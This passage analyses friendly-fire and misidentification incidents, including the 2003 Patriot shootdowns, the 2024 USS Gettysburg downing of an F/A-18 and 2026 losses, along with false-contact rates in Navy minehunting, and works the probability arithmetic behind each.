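It is uncertain how close the battery came to firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the equipment on automatic. If so, nobody could have vetoed a launch. However, in remarks reposted by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter at the scene, recalled that people there mistook the F-16's missile for a mortar attack.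 That confusion may have led to the story of the absent crew.

Such radar locks were not unusual. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews who had to manoeuvre hard, drop radar decoys and call control aircraft to break a Patriot radar's lock. Counts of aircraft shot down exclude these encounters.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, Hawley writes, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people a chance to recheck the target before firing.

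On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading for its own position. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that these matching reports made all three crews increasingly confident that the track was a missile.

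An officer at the command post then ordered the launchers brought to ready. Hawley says that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system launched two missiles, killing White. Under the standby rule, the system needed approval to fire, whereas before it had fired unless someone vetoed it. But the order that gave this approval was also used to prepare the launchers.

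The origin of the false track is disputed. Central Command said the crews had mistaken the aircraft for a missile but did not explain how. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference in the radar and believes there was no object where the display showed one. On this account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found White's aircraft nearby. An IFF query to the false track would have been useless because nothing was there to answer it.

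Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made a reliable reconstruction nearly impossible. Riggs, who was embedded with the unit, repeatedly saw false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion. John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and that this confused the computers.

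Whichever account is right, the second battery's report was weak confirmation, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and the same classification software. The operators had a better check on their console. Riggs writes that pressing one tab would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the launchers fired before anyone could look.

When the symbol for White's wingman also changed to that of a ballistic missile, officers at another battery, about 100 miles to the south, had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. They had more time because they were further from the front. This part of Riggs' story comes from unnamed Army sources.

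Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command post. Hawley considered this unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

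### Two in eleven or two in millions

The Army Research Laboratory began its own assessment in 2004, after the general in charge of air defence at Fort Bliss asked about the rate of fratricide, the military term for killing people on one's own side. Hawley's 2007 report gives the rate as 18% of engagements. US batteries engaged 11 targets, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

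Two events in 11 say little about the underlying rate. Suppose each engagement has the same probability p of being a fratricide, independently of the others. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value of p at which two or more fratricides would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the value at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^11 − 11p(1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 0.023

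(1 − p)^11 + 11p(1 − p)^10 + 55p²(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, so p = 0.518

The record is therefore compatible with a rate from about 2% to 52%. Even this range somewhat understates the uncertainty, because the 11 engagements did not all take place under the same conditions. Commanders changed the procedure after the first loss, and the system classified the two aircraft as different kinds of missile.

The Defense Science Board compared the same two losses with the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, which gives a much lower rate. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and about 60 Patriot fire units were deployed, so the possible sightings numbered in the millions. If every unit had seen every flight once, the total would be 2.46 million.

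| Denominator | Fratricide rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 US engagements | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| 2.46 million possible sightings | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 |

The estimates are no more certain with the larger denominators. The upper bound of each interval is still more than 20 times the lower bound, because the uncertainty comes from having only two losses.

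Each rate suits a different decision. A commander deciding whether batteries may fire without further confirmation needs the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, because the choice arises only when a crew is about to engage something. An air planner assessing the danger of flying past the batteries needs the rate per flight. Engineers setting a reliability requirement for the classification software need the rate per sighting. The Board cited the millions of sightings to show that even very rare errors would lead to the loss of aircraft in a war of this size.

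The percentage of engagements that were fratricides can be a badly misleading measure of the danger to pilots. If Iraq had fired many more ballistic missiles and the batteries had engaged 90 of them instead of nine, the same two aircraft losses would have made fratricides only 2 in 92 engagements, or about 2%, even though pilots faced the same danger.

The rate per flight also understates the danger while the batteries were free to fire. After White's death, the Air Force required specific permission for every Patriot engagement, and the batteries launched no more missiles in the campaign. The 41,000 flights cover 30 days. If they were spread evenly, more than half took place after that decision, so the earlier rate was closer to 1 in 10,000.

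The 18% and the rate per flight both depend on the crews as well as the software, because crews ignored most of the software's false tracks. Riggs puts the false tracks in the hundreds. If there were 200, to take an illustrative figure, and the nine missiles were the only real targets, only about 4% of missile labels would have been correct. The share is so low because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to 1, according to the Board. The crews must have filtered out nearly all the false labels, but two still led to fatal mistakes.

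### Success against ballistic missiles

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", and the evidence supports this. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the Board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. According to Army commanders, the first intercept protected a camp of about 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

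The targets were easier than the Scuds of 1991 in that they were fairly slow and did not break up in flight. But their short range left little time to intercept them, and commanders wanted intercepts at high altitude in case the warheads carried chemicals. Nine successes in nine attempts are also a small sample. By the calculation for error-free trials, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 28%.

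The record also does not cover every Iraqi missile. The Arms Control Association counted at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in the Army's history, and Patriot did not engage 14 of them. Four of those were out of range and one exploded soon after launch, but the Army gave no official explanation for the other nine. Some may have been heading for empty desert, so it would be wrong to count them all as misses.

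Patriot's success against missiles still matters in judging the fratricides. A rule that stopped every doubtful launch would have protected the pilots but might have let a missile through to a crowded camp. The Board therefore described automatic operation as the design needed for heavy missile attacks, but criticised its use where many friendly aircraft were flying.

### What testers knew before the war

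The Army had evidence of the problem long before 2003. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to confuse with a target. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found that the logic handled ambiguous aircraft tracks poorly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode.

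That caution faded after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds and the Army considered the results a triumph. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in that war. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the risks of relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people responsible for the system and its training. The Army instead used less experienced crews and shortened their training.

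Later operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army did not fully fix these faults in software upgrades, and information about them did not reach operator training or battle procedures. Evaluators tended to treat human errors as training problems to be addressed later, but nobody addressed them. They also assumed that operators would compensate for wrong classifications but never tested whether operators could.

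The weakness of IFF was also known. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it properly. According to an internal Army report that Riggs obtained through Pike, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the Army did not tell the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

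### Bad classifications or unprepared operators

One explanation of the losses is that the software's classifications were too unreliable. The loss of the Tornado supports this most clearly, because the software's criteria were too broad and the crew had no other information that could have contradicted the classification within a minute. Tighter criteria would have saved the aircraft even with the same crew. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. Even if that is true, the design may not have suited Iraq.

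Hawley emphasizes the operators' position more. In his view, designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to people, without asking whether people could do it. Automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, and long hours of watching made it hard for them to step in during the one minute when they were needed. Their training consisted largely of what an Army board called "rote drills". He argues that an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, regardless of the rules on human control.

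The F/A-18 case fits this argument better. The target's speed was available, and the southern battery's crew used it to reject a similar track. Riggs also reports that on the day after White's death, the display at the battery involved showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

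This episode slightly complicates Hawley's case for expertise, because the crew had learned overnight only that the software made this particular mistake, and had gained no new skill. A warning about the failure mode might have achieved much of what longer training was supposed to do. But a crew that distrusts every track will also ignore a real missile, and telling real missiles from misclassified aircraft under pressure takes skill.

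Later tests suggest that neither problem could be fixed quickly. In a 2006 test of software meant to correct the faults of 2003, Hawley's team still saw simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks. The test crews' training had also fallen short of its goals. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the Army had by then added a "Weapon Safe" setting that requires an operator's explicit consent before an engagement. But the Pentagon's head of operational testing found that Patriot now demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

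Hawley had grown less hopeful by 2017. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications, but it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Fratricides still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He also doubted that any training could make people reliable monitors of a system that rarely requires intervention. If he is right, better operators can reduce the harm from bad classifications but cannot eliminate it.

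### The chain of command around the Tornado

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, McCarthy (2013) extends the analysis beyond the battery. He uses a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson that treats an accident as a failure of control throughout an organisation. The analyst works up the chain of command and asks at each level which safety rule should have applied, who was responsible for it and what information they had.

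McCarthy found gaps at every level. Without a data link, the battery had neither the Mode 1 codes nor the wider air picture, so it relied on Mode 4 alone for identification. Its battalion knowingly let it operate this way to protect troops nearby. The battalion could have sent narrower missile criteria over the voice relay for the crew to enter by hand, but did not. The air command's approach procedure for Ali Al Salem did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries. McCarthy describes the Tornado's approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high and then dives towards the runway, following a path much like that of an anti-radiation missile.

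The thesis also notes that the ground check of an aircraft's IFF was not fully independent, because crews tested the set using the codes they had just loaded. This test can show that the set works, but an aircraft with the wrong codes will still pass. McCarthy recommends checking IFF against a separate source and querying every aircraft again at set points during its flight. A query in the air might have revealed that the Tornado's IFF was not responding, hours before the Patriot crew had to interpret its silence.

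McCarthy worked mainly from the British summary and the Defense Science Board's report, so the thesis adds little evidence about what happened. Some of its conclusions about higher commands are inferences, and McCarthy cannot explain why liaison officers between the air and land headquarters failed to prevent the conflict. The thesis's main contribution is to show that several people far from the battery could have prevented the shootdown, even with the same software and the same crew judgement.

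### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which were responding to Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data also list the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

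The shooter may not have been a ground battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected and that it was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. If a pilot fired, the case has little bearing on Patriot's classification software. Central Command declined to comment during its investigation. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) called the failure to identify the aircraft the most important missing piece.

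Friendly fire also brought down a US F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026). Verbalaitis (2026) reported two days later, in *U.S. Military Reveals Humiliating Twist in F-16 Scare*, that the pilot had ejected. As far as public reports show, investigators have not yet explained how the identification failed in either incident.

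## USS Gettysburg, 2024: identification equipment known to be failing

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one aircraft just after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. The ship's crew had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen. The cruiser's identification equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, but the people on watch believed it was working.

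The main evidence is a 152-page command investigation overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, which the Navy released with heavy redactions on 4 December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quote it at length. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more technically detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, but he relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation was finished.

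### The night of 21 December

Gettysburg was the air-defence commander for Truman's strike group, the ships and aircraft that operate with the carrier. It had rejoined the group in the Red Sea only on 18 December. Three days later, at about 5 p.m. GMT (8 p.m. local time), Truman launched the group's first strikes on Houthi targets. The cruiser's crew had not helped plan them, and the air wing's air-defence brief did not reach every unit involved.

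The Link 16 data link was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis struck back with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to voice concern, according to Air Force Times.

As the defending aircraft returned, a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information center and the ship's helicopter was coming in to land. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the F/A-18s appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts.

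Gettysburg fired its first missile at about 11:25 p.m. GMT. The target was an F/A-18 serving as a tanker, which had just refuelled the other F/A-18. Its crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. The ship fired at the second aircraft 92 seconds later, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. AP reports that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact, but the aircrew remembered seeing its motor burn out. The cruiser's crew also nearly fired on a third friendly aircraft, but someone on board yelled "abort".

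### Seven faults in one night

Watchstanders told investigators about four kinds of intermittent IFF failure. The table lists these with the other faults TWZ reports. The right-hand column is based partly on how such equipment normally works.

| Fault | Effect on what the watch could see |
|---|---|
| Stale IFF video | An old reply stayed on the screen, so a friendly symbol could mark a place the aircraft had already left. |
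| Missing Mode 5 replies | A friendly aircraft that had answered correctly looked like one that had not answered. |
| IFF not matching the shared radar picture | A friendly reply and the track of the aircraft that sent it appeared to be unrelated. |
| Spiral tracks | The track probably curled away from the aircraft's real path, so that replies no longer fitted it. |
| Link 16 outages | The positions and identities that friendly aircraft broadcast did not arrive. |
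| Reduced radar coverage | The ship could lose an aircraft while its helicopter landed, then detect it again as a new contact. |
| Radar fault on the E-2D Hawkeye | The radar aircraft overhead could not reliably fill the gap. |

The Navy training text *Identification Equipment* describes IFF video as the coded symbols that replies generate on a radar display. Mode 5 is the encrypted military mode that replaced Mode 4, the mode used in the Patriot cases. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and will not fire at a target that answers correctly. If so, the loss of a Mode 5 reply removed a symbol from the screen and also the last automatic safeguard against firing.

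The shared radar picture comes from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. Eyer believes CEC would have identified the F/A-18 independently of the ship's other systems, but reports that it was down that night.

Link 16 had been restored for more than two hours when the ship fired, but the investigators listed its position reports among the ship's deficiencies. Eyer offers two possible reasons: the aircraft was reportedly not transmitting on the link at that moment, and the cruiser's software was delaying some of the reports it received.

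The helicopter landing may have contributed most to the misidentification. A cruiser shuts down a large part of its radar while a helicopter lands, to avoid harming the helicopter. Eyer reports that at least one operator had obtained a correct reply from the F/A-18 before the shutdown. On this account, the crew then lost the identification along with the old track. When the radar detected the aircraft again after the landing, the crew labelled it an incoming missile.

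### Checks that shared a weak point

Gettysburg had several nominally independent checks. An aircraft could answer an IFF query, report its position over Link 16 or be recognized by its radar emissions, and other radars could track it when the ship's own could not. As far as is known, some of the failures, such as the helicopter landing and the E-2D's radar fault, coincided by chance, but others may have had a common cause.

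Eyer reports that IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare messages were all getting stuck in Aegis's Command and Decision system. One operator recognised the F/A-18 from its radar emissions and apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The report never got through the computer because of a fault that Navy engineers had known about since 2021. Press accounts of the investigation confirm the problems with IFF and position reports, but not the lost button-press report.

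A shared program greatly weakens a set of checks. Suppose that three checks each fail 10% of the time for their own reasons. If they are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. Now suppose that all three reach the watch through one program, which holds up every message 2% of the time. The chance of losing all three is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.021

That is about 21 times as high. A fourth check through the same program would lower it only to 2.0%. A voice report that bypasses the program would lower it to 0.2%, even if the report also failed one time in ten.

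A legal officer on the strike group admiral's staff saw friendly symbols on what the group had been treating as a missile, and a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit. According to Eyer, at least one person on the carrier announced on the air-defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not insistently enough to be heard above everything else. The battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire.

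Under the strike group's veto arrangement, Gettysburg could fire unless the admiral or the staff intervened. The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The shots were 92 seconds apart, so stopping the second would have required someone already following the same tracks and ready to overrule the cruiser.

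### When a missing reply means little

While the strike group was under attack, its ships were to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly", in Eyer's words. Under this rule, the weight given to a missing IFF reply should depend on whether the IFF equipment is working.

Suppose that one in ten contacts approaching the ships is a missile, that the rest are friendly aircraft, and that missiles never reply. When the equipment works, it fails to show a reply from 2% of friendly aircraft. The probability that a contact without a reply is a missile is then:

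0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 85%

If faults hide the replies of 60% of friendly aircraft, the probability is much lower:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 16%

These figures are invented, but the display would look the same in both cases. A crew that does not know about the faults will read a 16% chance as an 85% chance. A watch therefore needs to know the status of the equipment as much as it needs to know a contact's speed and altitude. The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed made matters worse because it implied that any contact that did not reply was hostile, however badly the IFF was working.

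### Why the watch did not know

The Navy noticed the problems well before the shootdown. Early in the deployment it identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, which affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination, according to Business Insider. Over the following weeks the IFF equipment had a series of failures, which the Navy calls "casualties", and the strike group left them essentially unaddressed.

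Information about the failures was lost at several points. According to TWZ, reports of them did not travel properly up the chain of command, and Eyer adds that the ship never reported that CEC was down. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch then changed while the aircraft were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Intermittent faults are especially easy to lose in a handover because an operator who has just seen the display recover may tell the next one in good faith that it works.

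The investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew could not see the problem on their screens, because a stale reply looks like a current one and a friendly aircraft whose reply has gone missing looks like a contact that never answered. A crew can test for this by querying an aircraft whose identity and position it already knows. If no reply appears, a missing reply from another contact is only weak evidence that it is not friendly.

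Eyer also blames the Navy's engineers. He writes that they delivered the Command and Decision software in a rush, with serious faults that they did not disclose to the ship, and that ships never learn which faults remain in a new program. This contradicts Watermolen's report that the Navy tells crews about unfixed defects. The Navy may disclose only some defects, but the public record does not establish what the Navy told Gettysburg's crew.

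### Eleven breakdowns a day

The ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The article credits this to "one account of the report" without naming it. The figure does not appear in the longer accounts by TWZ and Air Force Times, so it remains unconfirmed. If it is right, the expected number of breakdowns in a four-hour watch is:

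11 × 4 ÷ 24 ≈ 1.8

This assumes only that breakdowns are equally likely at any hour. If they are also independent, the chance of a watch without any is e^(−1.83), or about 16%. Some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours that night, according to WHRO. Over that time there would be about four breakdowns on average, and the chance of seeing none would be under 2%.

On these assumptions, anyone who had stood a few watches would have known that the equipment was unreliable. The new watch's ignorance is easier to explain if the breakdowns came in clusters, as software faults often do when the same conditions keep triggering them. If they all came in bursts of 11, with one burst a day on average, the expected number per four-hour watch would still be 1.8, but about 85% of watches would have none.

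The daily count also leaves out how long each breakdown lasted. Eleven five-minute breakdowns would disable the system for 4% of the day, while eleven one-hour breakdowns would disable it for 46%. A watch officer deciding how to treat a silent contact most needs to know whether IFF is working at that moment, and total downtime matters more to that decision than the number of breakdowns.

The maker's figure for most of the Navy's IFF interrogators is one failure in more than 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months of continuous use. Eleven breakdowns a day is one every 2.2 hours. The two figures may define failure differently, but a gap this large points to software or to the connections between systems rather than to worn-out hardware.

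### Crew errors and software faults

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser and cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means speaking up, and insisting if necessary, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The summary does not mention equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failures contributed. This may be true in the narrow sense that software faults are not mechanical, but the same article describes the IFF malfunction and the E-2D's faulty radar.

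The evidence against the crew and its commanders is still substantial. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A planned ten-day exercise for the whole group had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. One strike group official told investigators that the units had to "move down the list" of training tasks, with no time to retry anything that did not work.

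The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it wrong given all the information available. This standard is demanding because it may include facts that someone on the ship knew but never told the captain. The investigators also found that he had lost track of the situation and that the team could not help him regain it. But the captain, Hodges, did know that strike aircraft had been reassigned to defend the ships, which gave him reason to expect friendly aircraft nearby.

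A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation that upgraded its air defences, so the problem was not simply old equipment. Public accounts do not show whether the 2024 faults were related to the Aegis integration problems found in the 2011 IFF tests.

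More than 30 US surface warships took part in the fighting in the region, and Gettysburg is the only one publicly known to have shot down a friendly aircraft there. If many of them had the same IFF problem, it rarely led to a shootdown by itself, which supports the findings about training and coordination. But other crews may never have lost so many checks at once, and this count leaves out any near misses that stayed secret. A German warship also misidentified a US drone in February 2024 and fired at it, but a technical malfunction kept its missiles from reaching the target, according to Business Insider.

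Both explanations are probably needed. If Eyer is right about the automatic query, a single Mode 5 reply reaching the weapons software would have blocked the launch, whatever the crew believed. Even with the equipment as it was, a firm voice report from someone who had recognised the aircraft could also have prevented the launch.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports the criticism that the crew relied too heavily on the ship's technology. This criticism applies to anyone who knew about the failures and carried on as usual, but it seems less fair to operators who came on watch without being told. They had little reason to doubt their displays, and the responsibility for that lies with those who should have warned them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of that responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess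 the total risk building up in the strike group, including the condition of its equipment.

### The repairs since 2024

By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives. The money covered faults in Aegis generally, so the cost of the IFF repairs alone is unknown. Officials said the software work was still under way, and one told reporters, "I can't tell you with full confidence that we've addressed every single thing," according to Breaking Defense.

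No public account since then shows whether the repairs worked. The absence of another friendly shootdown by a US warship would be weak evidence that they did, because most ships did not shoot down friendly aircraft before the repairs either. The US F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026 is not direct evidence either way, because Central Command preliminarily found that another US aircraft fired on it, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

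A more direct measure would be the share of Mode 5 replies from known friendly aircraft that reach the right track on the display during a busy exercise. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of replies fail to reach it would require 299 successful queries in a row. The exercise would need to include helicopter landings, data-link outages and a change of watch, all of which happened on the night of the shootdown.

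## Hunting mines with sonar and laser: counting false contacts

A false alarm about a mine usually causes delay, because someone has to go back to the object and find out what it is, whereas a false alarm about an aircraft can kill people within minutes. Rocks, fish traps and scrap metal can all look like mines on sonar. A system that reports too many of these objects can fail at its job even if it finds every mine, because the shipping lane stays closed while sailors check them.

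Navies clear mines by sweeping or hunting, as the retired minehunter captain Sam Howard explains in Military Times' *The US Navy decommissioned Middle East minesweepers last year* (2026). Sweeping sets mines off with noise or a magnetic field, without requiring judgement about individual objects. Hunting means finding and destroying each mine, so the crew has to decide what each object is.

### Four steps from echo to explosion

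The table shows how the US Navy divides the work of hunting.

| Step | Equipment | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | A sonar towed through the water, or a laser on a helicopter for mines near the surface | The sensor's software and its operator |
| Classify it as mine-like or not | An analysis station, usually after the vehicle has returned | Sailors, or software that sorts the sonar images before sailors review them |
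| Identify it as a mine or something else | A camera or other optical sensor on a return visit | Sailors |
| Neutralise it | A small explosive vehicle, or a charge that a diver attaches | A helicopter crew or a dive team |

The Navy began the Remote Minehunting System in 1993 and cancelled it in 2016. Its unmanned diesel vehicle ran almost submerged, towed a sonar called the AN/AQS-20A and recorded the data on a removable hard drive. After the ship recovered the vehicle, sailors copied the data to an analysis station and marked anything that looked like a mine.

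They then planned more trips over the same water, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. For objects on the bottom, the vehicle went back with an optical sensor. For objects higher in the water, sailors checked whether the contact was still in the same place, since a school of fish would move but a moored mine would not. Contacts that persisted went to a helicopter crew for identification and destruction.

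### False classification density

The standard measure of false alarms in this work is the false classification density, the number of harmless objects wrongly called mine-like per unit of area searched. It largely determines the human workload:

hours of checking = area × density × minutes per object ÷ 60

Suppose sonar picks up 10 false contacts per square mile over an area of 100 square miles. Checking all 1,000 at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, or about two weeks of work around the clock. If the area also holds 20 mines and the sonar finds them all, the predictive value of a contact, meaning the chance that it is a mine, is about 2%.

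Dividing by area makes the measure useful for planning, but it also makes the result depend on the seabed. Suppose the system wrongly classifies 5% of harmless mine-sized objects as mines. A smooth bottom with 40 such objects per square mile produces 2 false contacts per square mile, and a rocky one with 1,000 produces 50, so the second crew has 25 times as many to check with equally good equipment. A density from a test is therefore of little use without a description of the bottom. In its fiscal year 2008 report, DOT&E found that the Remote Minehunting System could detect mines in shallower minefields when the bottom was smooth and had little clutter, but was less capable in other conditions.

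### A requirement with no limit on false contacts

The Navy's original requirement for the system set no maximum false classification density. DOT&E pointed this out in its first report on the programme, *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)* (fiscal year 2006), and warned that the system could meet its requirements while reporting so many false contacts that a commander would avoid a safe area.

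The density of false contacts in that year's trial was high, although DOT&E thought poor operator training might have been partly to blame. The testers also could not determine how well the sonar found mines, because they were unsure where some of the dummy mines lay. A contact 100 yards from a dummy's recorded position could be the dummy or a rock, and nobody can count misses or false contacts without knowing which.

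The Navy later set limits on the sonar's false classification density, and the sonar exceeded them. DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2013 that the density was too high in two of three search modes, and a year later that it was too high in all modes. The public reports give neither the limits nor the measured densities, so an outsider cannot tell by how much the sonar exceeded the limits.

DOT&E noted in 2014 that the requirement for how fast the whole system should search had "no limit on false alarms". Under such a requirement, a search that leaves 1,000 contacts to check counts the same as one that leaves ten. The requirement also left out the time for planning, travelling to the area, reviewing the sonar data, following up false contacts and recovering from breakdowns. DOT&E concluded that the system could meet all its main requirements and still not support the mission.

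### Repeated passes

To reduce false contacts, the Navy searched the same area more than once and used software to compare the results. Contacts that did not reappear came off the list. This saves time only if it removes enough false contacts. In the example above, suppose a second pass takes 60 hours. If it removes 70% of the false contacts, the remaining 300 take 100 hours to check, and the total falls from 333 hours to 160. If it removes only 10%, the total rises to 360 hours.

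Deleting every contact that appears on only one of two passes can also discard real mines. If the sonar detects a given mine on 90% of passes, independently each time, it will detect that mine on both passes only 81% of the time. The crew would then miss 19% of mines, compared with 10% on a single pass.

DOT&E reported that, in tests, making several passes reduced the density of false contacts to the Navy's limits under some conditions, but made little difference under others that crews would meet in service. In the autumn 2014 trial, far more false contacts remained in the water column after several passes than the Navy had predicted. The extra passes also undermined the Navy's planning, because its estimates of how much area a ship could cover assumed that one pass would be enough.

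### Mines dropped from the list and mines counted twice

In the 2014 trial, the sonar correctly detected some of the dummy mines on its first pass, but the sailors failed to hand them off to the helicopter crew for destruction. The sonar's detection rate would not include these misses. The contact-management software later broke down, and the sailors had to track contacts by hand. DOT&E found that they could not complete a realistic mission without help from testers who knew where the targets were, which they would not have in a war.

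False contacts probably made this worse. DOT&E warned that large numbers of contacts slow manual matching and increase the chance of dropping a real mine. A high false classification density can therefore lead to missed mines.

In the 2015 trial, by contrast, the software listed single mines as several contacts. In most of these cases, the ship sent the helicopter to attack a mine it had already destroyed. Altogether, the helicopter crews used 107 practice neutralisers against 66 targets, according to DOT&E. Duplicates account for only part of the excess, since broken fibre-optic links between helicopter and neutraliser also spoiled many attacks in earlier tests.

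Errors can enter at every handover, so the whole sequence can succeed much less often than any single step. If detection, classification, handover and neutralisation each succeed 90% of the time, independently, only 66% of the mines are destroyed.

### Hours between failures

The vehicle was required to average 75 hours between failures serious enough to stop a mission. The Navy and DOT&E disagreed widely about how close it came. The right-hand column applies each figure to a 14-hour trip, the length DOT&E used to describe the system's weekly output, and assumes a constant failure rate.

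| Estimate | Hours between failures | Chance of completing a 14-hour trip |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 75 | 83% |
| Navy, by June 2013 | 213.7 | 94% |
| Navy, after tests in autumn 2013 | 192.5 | 93% |
| DOT&E, from the same autumn tests | 31.3 | 64% |
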